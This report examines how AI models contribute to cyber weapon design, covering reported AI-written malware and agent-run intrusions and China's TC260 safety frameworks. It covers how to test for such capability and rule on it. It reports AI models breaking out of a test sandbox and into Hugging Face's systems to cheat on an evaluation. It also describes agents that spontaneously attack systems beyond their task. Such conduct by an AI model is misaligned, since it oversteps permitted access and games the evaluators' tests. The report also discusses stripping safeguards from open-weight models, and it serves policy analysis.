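# AI systems that can design cyber weapons: how governments classify the risk and test for it

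## What it means for an AI system to design a cyber weapon

A cyber weapon is software built to damage, disrupt or secretly control someone else's computer systems. People have written such software by hand for decades. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and computer code, can now do part of the work. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build these models, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a safety framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. How much a model adds to that risk depends on which parts of a weapon it can make and how hard those parts are for people to make without it.

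### From flaw to weapon

An attack on a computer usually begins with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more broadly to include weak security procedures. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet, usually because it does not know about it. The name refers to the zero days the victim has had to respond.

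Malware is software written to harm a system or to act on it without its owner's consent. It does not always need an exploit. Attackers often trick users into running it, according to a computer science page at Rutgers University.

Scholars disagree about which malware counts as a cyber weapon. Herbert Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, says a weapon needs a means of penetration and a payload, the program that acts on the system once the attacker is inside. Herr (2014), in *PrEP*, divides a weapon into a propagation method, one or more exploits and a payload, and applies the term only to combinations designed to have destructive physical or digital effects. Thomas Rid's definition, which the National Security Archive reproduces, covers any code used or meant to threaten or cause harm to structures, systems or living beings. A program that silently copies a ministry's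 files is a cyber weapon under Lin's definition but probably not under Herr's. Lin gives a practical reason for using the term more broadly. Espionage and sabotage differ only in the payload, which an attacker can sometimes replace remotely, so a victim who discovers an intrusion usually cannot tell which is under way.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, malware that spread around the world on 27 June 2017, had all of these parts. *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, traces the malware's entry to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. By 14 April, more than ten weeks before the malware spread, the attackers had broken into the program's development environment through a backdoor that let them run commands and download more tools.

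Once inside a network, NotPetya spread without human help. It stole Windows passwords with a modified version of Mimikatz, an existing tool, and used them to reach other machines through Windows' own administration software. It also carried EternalBlue and EternalRomance, which exploit flaws in a Windows file-sharing protocol. CISA judged the stolen passwords the more effective method in most cases. The payload then encrypted the victim's files and, where it had administrator rights, the part of the disk that starts the computer. It displayed a ransom note, but CISA found no link between the encryption key and the identification code given to victims, so the attackers may have had no way to restore the files of anyone who paid. Demers, the US assistant attorney general who announced charges over the attack, called the ransom demand a false flag.

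The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, on an October 2020 indictment, puts the losses from the NotPetya cyberattack at nearly $1 billion for three victims alone. One of them, the Heritage Valley hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. Fortune (2018) reported that the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" and estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

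Little of this was new. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaws behind both exploits on 14 March, fifteen weeks before the attack, so they were no longer zero-days. The attackers added access to a supplier and the engineering that combined existing pieces into something that ran unattended. That took a team. The indictment accuses four of the six officers of developing components of NotPetya, though this remains unproven. So a model could help someone build a very damaging weapon without finding a new vulnerability, and a test that looked only for new vulnerabilities would miss this.

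Stuxnet, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, required much rarer knowledge. Lin writes that weapons against machinery require expertise in that machinery and sometimes a faithful replica to practise on; Stuxnet's makers had one at the Israeli nuclear complex at Dimona. *Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) proposed a similar general rule that greater destructive potential requires more time, intelligence and resources, and probably narrows the range of targets. NotPetya, in 2017, does not fit the second part of this rule well. It did enormous, indiscriminate damage because so many organisations ran the same operating system on connected machines, a condition that Lin calls a monoculture and singles out as dangerous for this reason.

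### The attack chain

Security specialists describe an attack as a series of stages. AI developers borrow the specialists' schemes, mainly the Cyber Kill Chain, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The schemes divide the stages differently, but most attacks involve the following steps in roughly this order.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning what systems the target runs, who works there and how the systems connect. Lin stresses that a weapon may have no effect at all without accurate and timely information of this kind. A language model could read and sort public material far faster than a person, and could interpret the output of scanning tools. For ordinary office networks, this work takes labor more than rare skill.

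The attacker then prepares the tools, the stage where human skill has been scarcest. A model could search source code for flaws, analyse compiled programs, and write and debug exploits. The Frontier Model Forum counts discovering zero-days and developing complex malware among the bottlenecks of offensive work, and nearly every company in its survey of safety frameworks treats zero-day discovery as a warning sign. But simple malware, such as code that encrypts files or records keystrokes, is fairly ordinary programming put to a bad use.

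Attackers may get in through a deceptive email, a stolen password, an exploit against an internet-facing machine, or a compromised supplier, as with M.E.Doc. Models can help with the emails by writing fluent, personalised messages in many languages. Criminals could already write effective emails without models, so the gain is mostly in volume and quality.

After entry, the attacker has to gain higher privileges on the first machine, move to others and avoid notice. The Forum lists this among the bottlenecks too. It requires judgement because the operator does not know the network and any wrong step may alert the defenders. NotPetya followed a fixed routine instead and made no attempt to avoid notice. A model that can read each machine's output and choose the next command could, in principle, adapt as it goes.

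The last stage is the effect, which may be theft, encryption or deletion of data, or interference with equipment. The code is simple for office computers, but for industrial equipment it requires specialist knowledge, as Stuxnet did. A model could explain manuals and control systems but could not supply a replica of the equipment for testing.

A lack of skill has never completely prevented people from launching cyberattacks. Lin notes that service providers will attack a target of the customer's choosing for a fee. A capable model lowers the price and may remove the need to find a willing accomplice.

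Rules and test reports use several labels for different parts of this chain. "Malicious code generation", as the Forum uses it, is the narrowest and means writing code for a specific harmful behaviour, with no particular target. "Cyber weapon design" covers combining such code with ways to enter systems and spread. "Offensive cyber capability" covers every skill an attacker uses, including reconnaissance and deception, which may involve no code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), an assessment of 18 language models, uses "cyber offence" as the name of a whole risk area. A good score under one label does not imply a good score under another, because a model may write flawless file-encrypting code but fail to navigate a network of ten machines.

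### Uplift and autonomous attack

Shanghai AI Lab distinguishes two ways a model could cause harm. In uplift, a person conducts the attack and the model helps them do it better, faster or more cheaply. In an autonomous attack, the AI system itself plans and carries out the steps, from reconnaissance to the final objective. The thresholds in the Forum members' safety frameworks mostly follow the same division.

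Uplift is a concern chiefly because many people want to do damage and few know how. The Forum observes that companies' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out states and other expert groups, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. This seems to be a gap. Each member of an expert team gains less from a model than a novice does, but the team already has the access, money and patience that a novice lacks. Such a team carried out the NotPetya attack, if the indictment is right.

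Autonomy raises a different concern about scale. Copies of an autonomous system could work on many targets at once, whereas human operators need sleep and can attend to only a few networks at a time. The autonomous route also doesn't require a malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident disclosed in July 2026 in which OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. In practice the two routes overlap, since a person may hand over three stages of an attack and keep the other two.

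An autonomous attack requires an agent, not just a model that answers questions. Shanghai AI Lab's set-up is typical. The model decides what to do, and a memory holds the task description and everything that has happened so far. The model acts through tools, which are a command line and a Python interpreter on a computer with common security software and internet access. The agent works in a loop. The model reasons about the situation and issues a command, the computer returns the result, and the model uses that result to decide what to do next. The loop ends when the agent submits a correct answer or reaches a limit.

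Failure under a tight limit is weak evidence about what an attacker with a larger budget could get out of the same model. One such limit is a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, which are fragments often about the size of a short word. Shanghai AI Lab set coarser limits with a similar effect, allowing one run per task, 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. Its tasks were capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. An agent that was one command away from the string at message 30 received the same mark as an agent that had made no progress.

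### Why defenders need the same skills

A software maker can use the same model an attacker would use to find vulnerabilities, and then repair them. Lin says finished weapons also have defensive uses, because an organisation that has strengthened its systems needs to attack them to learn whether the work succeeded. CSIS cites an AI competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face reported that AI had helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

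These skills don't help attackers and defenders equally. A defender benefits from the discovery of a flaw only after someone writes a patch and users install it, and the EternalBlue exploit still worked on unpatched computers fifteen weeks after Microsoft issued a patch. Some skills are also more useful for attack than others. Defenders routinely look for flaws, but few need to make a destructive payload harder to remove.

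Dual use of this kind exists in biology and chemistry too, but cyber weapons are harder to regulate, partly because a cyber operation takes place entirely on computers. A biological or chemical weapon requires materials and a laboratory, which gives regulators something to control. For instance, companies that synthesise DNA can screen their customers and orders. CSIS gives the lack of such physical requirements as a main reason why AI-related threats have materialised faster in cyber operations than in other fields.

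The other difference is political. Lin observes a settled consensus that anyone who uses a biological weapon is in the wrong, but no such consensus about cyber weapons. Police forces use them against criminals. Nearly all states spy, and each regards its own spying as legitimate. EternalBlue came from the US National Security Agency, which had known about the underlying flaw for years and kept it from Microsoft in order to use it. A rule against the skill would therefore restrict defenders, as well as governments that don't want to be restricted, but a rule against harmful purposes would be hard to apply because the code looks the same whatever its purpose.

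### What a test can establish

Tests of AI systems for cyber weapon design address three separate questions: whether a model can design such a weapon, whether it will do so when asked, and whether that would change how much harm occurs.

Capability tests measure how far a model can get when testers give it tools and encouragement and often switch off its safeguards. The tasks range from written questions through capture-the-flag puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines.

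Safeguard tests check whether a model, or the product around it, refuses harmful requests or blocks the answers with a filter. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could do what was asked. According to the Forum, developers often test before they add safety measures, to find the model's maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how much the measures help. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, the earlier result matters more, because whoever downloads the model can also try to remove its refusals.

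The hardest thing to measure is whether a model would change the harm that occurs. Carter Musheno's CSIS piece describes an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, which represents a specified harmful outcome. The attacker already has some of the rungs, and the model may supply others. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that the model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The same test score can indicate a large added risk if the attacker is a novice and almost none if the attacker is a military intelligence unit.

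The most direct evidence of uplift comes from controlled trials, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others with a search engine or similar resources. Many evaluations infer uplift instead. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, uses capture-the-flag tasks, arguing that the puzzles correspond to skills an attacker needs. No human attacker takes part, so the benefit to a person is assumed from the model's score. Trial results are also hard to judge against companies' thresholds, which refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed measure of any of these, so two companies could get the same result from the same trial and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

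## Malware and attacks already made with AI

Between November 2025 and November 2026, AI companies and security firms published evidence that attackers had used language models to write malware, develop an exploit and run break-ins. The cases differ in how much the model did and how firmly investigators could establish the model's role.

### VoidLink

The best-documented piece of AI-written malware is VoidLink, which the security company Check Point described in January 2026. VoidLink runs on Linux, hides itself on an infected machine, takes remote commands and surveys the cloud systems around it. It has more than 30 add-on modules for use after a break-in. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the company's analysts first took the program for the product of a larger development effort by an advanced group.

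Then they found a server directory that the developer had left open. It held source code, planning documents and automatically generated files from TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance. Those files included parts of the developer's instructions. The developer had given the model a description of the intended architecture, and apparently a small existing codebase, and had asked for a plan. The model divided the work among three imaginary teams, with schedules and coding standards for each. It then appears to have written the program in stages while the developer directed, tested and corrected it.

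The earliest plan for VoidLink dates from 27 November 2025. By 4 December the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point gave the leaked specifications to a model in the same programming environment, and the model began to produce code resembling VoidLink's in structure and content.

This is strong evidence that a model wrote most of the code. Check Point infers that one person directed it, but calls this only "likely". The time saved is less certain, because Check Point compares less than a week of actual work with a 30-week plan that the model itself wrote. Nobody knows how long a human team would have needed. Check Point named no victims. VoidLink shows what a capable developer could build, but it is unknown what the malware would have achieved against defended networks.

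### Malware that calls a model, and a zero-day

VoidLink's developer used a model before any attack began. In 2025 Google reported malware that uses AI during the attack to generate malicious scripts and change its own code to avoid detection. *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, published later by *The Next Web*, describes malware of this kind that relied on Google's own model, Gemini. Such a program sends a request to a model over the internet and acts on the reply. Security software that looks for known code may miss it, because the code keeps changing. But the program stops working properly if the model's provider closes the attacker's account. It is also easy to tell that the program uses AI, because it has to contain some means of reaching the model.

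AI's role was harder to establish in a case that Google's threat intelligence group published on 11 May 2026. The group had found a criminal gang with a zero-day exploit for a widely used open-source administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it believes that the criminals developed the exploit with AI and that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented a wide-scale attack.

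Google did not identify the model but doubted that it was Gemini, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). Google had to infer the AI's role from the code. Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* (2026) counts three telltale features. Bonifield (2026), in The Verge, describes one of them, an apparently invented severity rating for the flaw. Such a rating is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The criminals' role is therefore largely unknown, apart from their plan to use the exploit.

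### Models that run the break-in

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points, according to Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026). As the tool's supplier, Anthropic is well placed to see how customers use it, but outsiders cannot easily check what the company reports. The percentage could also understate the human role, because choosing a target or deciding to continue may take a person only minutes and still determine whether the operation succeeds.

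*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike on 29 October 2026, describes the case with the widest reach. It involves Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX contains no model, so the operator connects one. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives this model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Vapor Panda mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

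Over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike traced activity in at least 14 countries to a single ARTEX controller. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American semiconductor and defence firms. The controller intermittently exposed its own files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from them. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the transcripts show that a human operator set goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, while the agents chose the commands and tried another route when one failed. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator also supplied a stolen data file from 2022, and the agents used the old keys in it to read mailboxes.

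The main gain was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that human operators typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, far more than Shanghai AI Lab's 30-message limit would allow.

The number of successful attacks is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor. The company also told CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this figure includes intrusions in which the company has only moderate confidence. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

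Two banks did report breaches after an earlier ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial firms. The breaches affected 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). CrowdStrike again relied on records that the attacker had left exposed, including session histories. These records showed that the attacker used ARTEX to find flaws and break into services, and asked Anthropic's Claude for help finding buyers for the stolen data.

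A person stayed in charge of all these intrusions. In September 2026, Google's researchers wrote that they had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later they described exploit_agent, a framework that compares software before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed and attacks systems that have not yet installed it. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. The framework automated only those stages, not a whole attack. Google found it on an exposed server, where the evidence indicated an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, according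 to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. That interest does not confirm that any of the sites were breached.

### Reasons for doubt

Much of this activity is ordinary hacking done faster. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said of the November findings in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues". Meyers made a similar point about Vapor Panda in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Rohit Nambiar, who helped write Google's report on ARTEX, dismissed the activity it covered as the work of "unsophisticated skids", slang for low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's tools.

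Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese attacker whose DeepSeek-based agent chose its own targets, downloaded published exploits and tried them without further instructions. In one session it found 84 servers running a particular program and classified one as vulnerable, but its attack on that server failed. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that none of the autonomous attacks succeeded. The same person attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three. Unit 42 still called the agent a working autonomous offensive capability, which seems generous given that it never broke into a system. The agent did sort through possible targets in minutes, a job that Unit 42 thought would take a person hundreds of hours.

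Most criminals have been less methodical. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that forum users mainly typed requests for malware into a model as they would into a search engine. Many wanted to run models on their own computers, where a provider's rules would not apply, but one seller of attack tools concluded that doing so was more of a burden than a help. That judgement may be out of date. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 reported that DeepSeek models dominated the ARTEX installations analysed, partly because they were cheap and showed few safeguards. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that DeepSeek's open-weight models are also popular with hackers because they can run locally.

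Nearly all the evidence also comes from companies with something to sell. Google's post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) publicises its November findings and promotes its own defence product. CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included installing a monitoring tool such as its own Falcon, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). Anthropic's position is more mixed, since its disclosure both embarrassed the company and advertised the power of its model.

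These interests are a good reason to distrust phrases such as "new era" and to ask which cases the companies chose to publish. They are a weaker reason to reject the details of the reported attacks, because some of the remarks that most play down the threat come from the companies' own analysts, and the South Korean banks had no product to promote. Attacks that use familiar techniques can also still do harm, as NotPetya did.

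### Why AI's part is hard to detect

Check Point also replies to the sceptics that AI-written malware may be common but go unnoticed. Analysts who examined VoidLink's code saw professional engineering and no sign that a model had written it. They learned of the AI's role from the open directory. Check Point concludes that investigators should assume AI involvement by default, even when they see no sign of it.

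Analysts usually have only the finished program, and a compiled program retains little evidence of how it was made. Clues such as an invented severity rating appear in the explanatory text around the code, which an author can remove. During a live intrusion, the model may never run on the victim's computers. In November 2026, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the model ran on the attackers' server and the program on the victim's machine only carried out the commands it received. Investigators can sometimes identify an agent by its speed or by the traces it carelessly leaves. ARTEX, for example, puts its own name in file and account names and generates hundreds of log entries through trial and error.

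The model's provider may see more, as Anthropic apparently did with GTG-1002. But when attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the provider can't see how they use it.

The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. VoidLink, the Unit 42 case, both ARTEX campaigns that CrowdStrike described and exploit_agent all came to light at least in part because someone left files exposed. Careful attackers are probably missing from the record, and they may well be the more capable ones, but this doesn't show how many there are. If a lack of traces counted as evidence that AI was used, no discovery could count against the claim. Check Point's default assumption is sensible advice for keeping an open mind during an investigation, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much malware models have written.

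### Whether attackers could have managed without AI

No published case shows that AI has produced a weapon its users could not have built without it. VoidLink comes closest in sophistication, but Check Point credits its developer with deep security knowledge, and such a person could perhaps have written it without AI, more slowly or with colleagues. Vapor Panda had been breaking into governments and companies for years before it adopted ARTEX. The agents let the group pursue far more targets at once, but CrowdStrike does not attribute the backdoor the group installed to AI.

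The zero-day exploit is harder to judge. If a model found a flaw that the criminals could not have found themselves, it gave them a new ability. Google's evidence is mainly about who wrote the code and does not show how skilled the criminals were.

The FBI makes the strongest claim about novices, warning in its alert that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. That may be right, and CrowdStrike thought one person probably carried out the South Korean attacks. But investigators have not shown what that person could do without the tool, and most people who use ARTEX may have some expertise even if it requires little.

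The effects so far have been espionage and theft. VoidLink and Vapor Panda's backdoor give an operator secret control of a computer, which makes them cyber weapons by Lin's broad definition, though probably not by Herr's narrower one. No case here caused destruction on the scale of NotPetya or damaged machinery as Stuxnet did. In several cases, a few people did work that used to take more people or more time. For attackers who already had the skill, the shortage of people and time may have been the main obstacle.

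## How Chinese government rules treat AI-made malware

DeepSeek, whose models turned up in several of the attacks above, is a Chinese company and must follow Chinese rules. The main rule for people who write malware is an old one, Article 286 of the Criminal Law. It punishes anyone who deliberately makes or spreads destructive programs, if the consequences are serious, and has no exception for code that a model wrote. The newer rules for companies that build models consist of technical standards, guidance documents and, since October 2026, a draft list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

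### The test before a public launch

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards and most of its AI security standards. In February 2024 it published TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document supports 2023 government measures that require companies to file most public chatbots with the cyberspace regulator. A company tests its service against the requirements, or hires someone else to, and submits the results with its filing. In November 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over this role and kept the same basic test. The T means the standard is recommended, but a company that wants the regulator to accept its filing has good reason to follow it.

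In its general provisions, TC260-003 tells providers to be cautious with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also tells them to pay particular attention to the risk that people will use generative AI for "编写恶意软件" (writing malicious software) or for making biological or chemical weapons. The sentence that lists malware and these weapons places no other duty on providers.

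The test is much more specific. The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out unacceptable answers. The questions have to cover 31 risks, which an annex sorts into five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls for subversion or separatism
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
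- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical advice

Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

A separate part of the test checks refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the same 17 risks, and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture or people's health and occupations. The provider then samples at least 300 from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the others. The 5 per cent limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question near a sensitive subject.

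Malware is not among the 31 risks. The closest fit is a catch-all at the end of the first group, for other content that Chinese law prohibits. If a provider filled that whole category with requests for malware but wrote only the minimum number of questions, about 25 of the 1,000 sampled questions would concern malware, and a model can pass with up to 100 bad answers. The refusal sample would contain about 12 such requests, and a model can pass even if it answers 15 questions it should refuse. A model could therefore write malware every time a tester asked and still pass both parts.

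This test also checks only safeguards. That fits the purpose of the 2023 measures, which mainly concern what chatbots tell the public, but it means a company can complete the filing without learning whether its model could run an attack.

### Cyber weapons in the 2024 framework

TC260 dealt with cyberattacks more directly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a general guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them. Under "cyberspace risks", the committee warns that people can use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, generate malicious code, send phishing emails and scan networks. It expects this to make attacks easier to launch and harder to defend against.

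The committee lists the other entry, on dual-use technology, under "real-world risks". It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers "designing cyber weapons" that attack a wide range of targets by methods such as automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

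TC260's countermeasures do not list cyber weapons with the other weapons. They tell developers to exclude sensitive data from their training data in high-risk fields "such as nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". They also ask for better ways to trace how customers use AI systems, in order to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, and give the same four examples. The phrase "such as" leaves room for cyber weapons. The measures listed under cyberspace risks aim to protect models from tampering and prevent leaks of personal information. None of them addresses requests for malware. The closest is a general instruction to limit services to their intended scope and cut features that people might abuse.

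The committee does not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that removing data on vulnerabilities and exploits would make a model worse at repairing software, which many customers want, while removing data on nerve agents would not make it much worse at anything they want. If that was the committee's reasoning, its choice was sensible, but it still named a danger without giving a specific measure against it.

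### The 2025 revision

TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025. According to People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the preface attributes the update to advances in AI that had been "beyond expectation", including small, efficient open models that made AI systems much easier to deploy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing Chinese concern in the same period about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

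The warning about weapons became longer and narrower. The committee now worried about losing control of "knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as quoted by People's Daily Online. Models train on broad datasets that may contain basic knowledge of such weapons, and some can look up documents while they answer. Extremists or terrorists could use such models to learn how to design and make these weapons. The passage does not mention cyber weapons.

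The committee may still have considered cyber weapons as serious as it had a year earlier. The new passage is about the spread of knowledge, and malware fits that poorly because a model that writes it supplies part of the weapon itself, not just instructions.

Besides listing risks, Version 2.0 includes new technical measures such as kill switches, along with evaluation systems, shared risk databases and grading of risks by sector, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

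### Version 3.0 and autonomous cyber weapons

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It wrote the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives attacks on computer systems their own section, 2.2.3, among the risks that come from using AI. The section begins with the spread of attack capability. The committee writes that an attacker can carry out a complex attack by giving orders in ordinary language, and can even "构建自主网络攻击武器并扩散" (build autonomous cyberattack weapons and spread them). In 2024 the committee was concerned about AI that helps to design a weapon, and it is now also concerned about weapons that run on their own.

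Much security software relies on fixed rules and samples of known malware. TC260 also sees a risk that such defences will fail structurally when attacks can change tactics automatically. It adds that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace.

The last entry covers attacks that no user intended. An agent pursuing a legitimate task may overstep its rules, "自发生成网络攻击意图" (spontaneously form an intention to attack) and break into a system. The committee says that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. It cites research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks, got past the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks. In another passage it mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real external systems to improve their test scores. This description matches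 the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though the committee names no company.

The entry on spreading capability corresponds closely to uplift, and the entry on agents to autonomous attack. The two call for different measures. A company can restrict what an agent may access to keep it from overstepping. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean opinion column, describes an appendix on agents under which companies should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it. These are reasonable precautions for a company that runs agents in its own offices, but they would not hinder someone who downloads a model and uses it to work on malware, since that person decides what the agent may do.

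TC260 warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy afterwards. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules.

It is unclear whether version 3.0 ranks cyber weapons below nuclear, biological and chemical ones. Cyberattacks now have a separate heading, which makes them more prominent than in 2024, when cyber weapons came at the end of a list of other weapons. But the heading does not show how they compare with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee's principles also call for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks, but do not specify which risks count as catastrophic.

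### Why Chinese officials became more worried

Statements by officials that September help explain the new emphasis. Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, said on 1 September that advanced models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. She also pointed to recent cases in which models being tested had got into real systems outside the test environment, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

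The state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more specific in an article that the magazine 《中国网信》 put online on 13 September, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. He listed six risks from AI, the second of which was a disruptive change in cyber attack and defence. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he named two American models as landmarks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that AI was markedly improving vulnerability discovery and the efficiency of malware development, and was raising the level of weaponisation. He described a new stage in which finding flaws becomes an industry, attack and defence run automatically, and AI fights AI.

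The minister's main concern was attacks on China. He wrote that cheaper and easier attacks put its critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he also criticised, without naming the United States, countries that restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security. His article is a political statement and adds no duty for developers, but it shows that the ministry responsible for counter-espionage regarded AI-assisted malware as a matter of state security. Other governments have grounds for the same worry about China, since CrowdStrike and Anthropic attribute major campaigns described in the previous section to groups linked to it.

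### How the framework grades risk, and who would check

TC260 grades risks by factors that include where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The grading has five levels, according to OhmyNews, and each industry is to work out its own detailed rules. This kind of scheme suits systems that control trains or advise patients, where harm depends heavily on the setting and the number of users.

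This grading method suits malware less well. A coding model with a few hundred users could do great damage if one of them used it to build something like NotPetya, and the user count would not reflect that risk. The intelligence factor might raise the grade of a very capable model, but general intelligence is not the same as skill at building weapons, and a small model trained specially for attacks could score low on all three factors. The frameworks by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI start from dangerous capabilities instead.

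Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they manage the risks of AI products. According to OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, which in turn feed into industry rules, so a warning in the framework can later become a requirement. This does not always happen. TC260-003 mentioned malware in February 2024, but the required test had no category for it.

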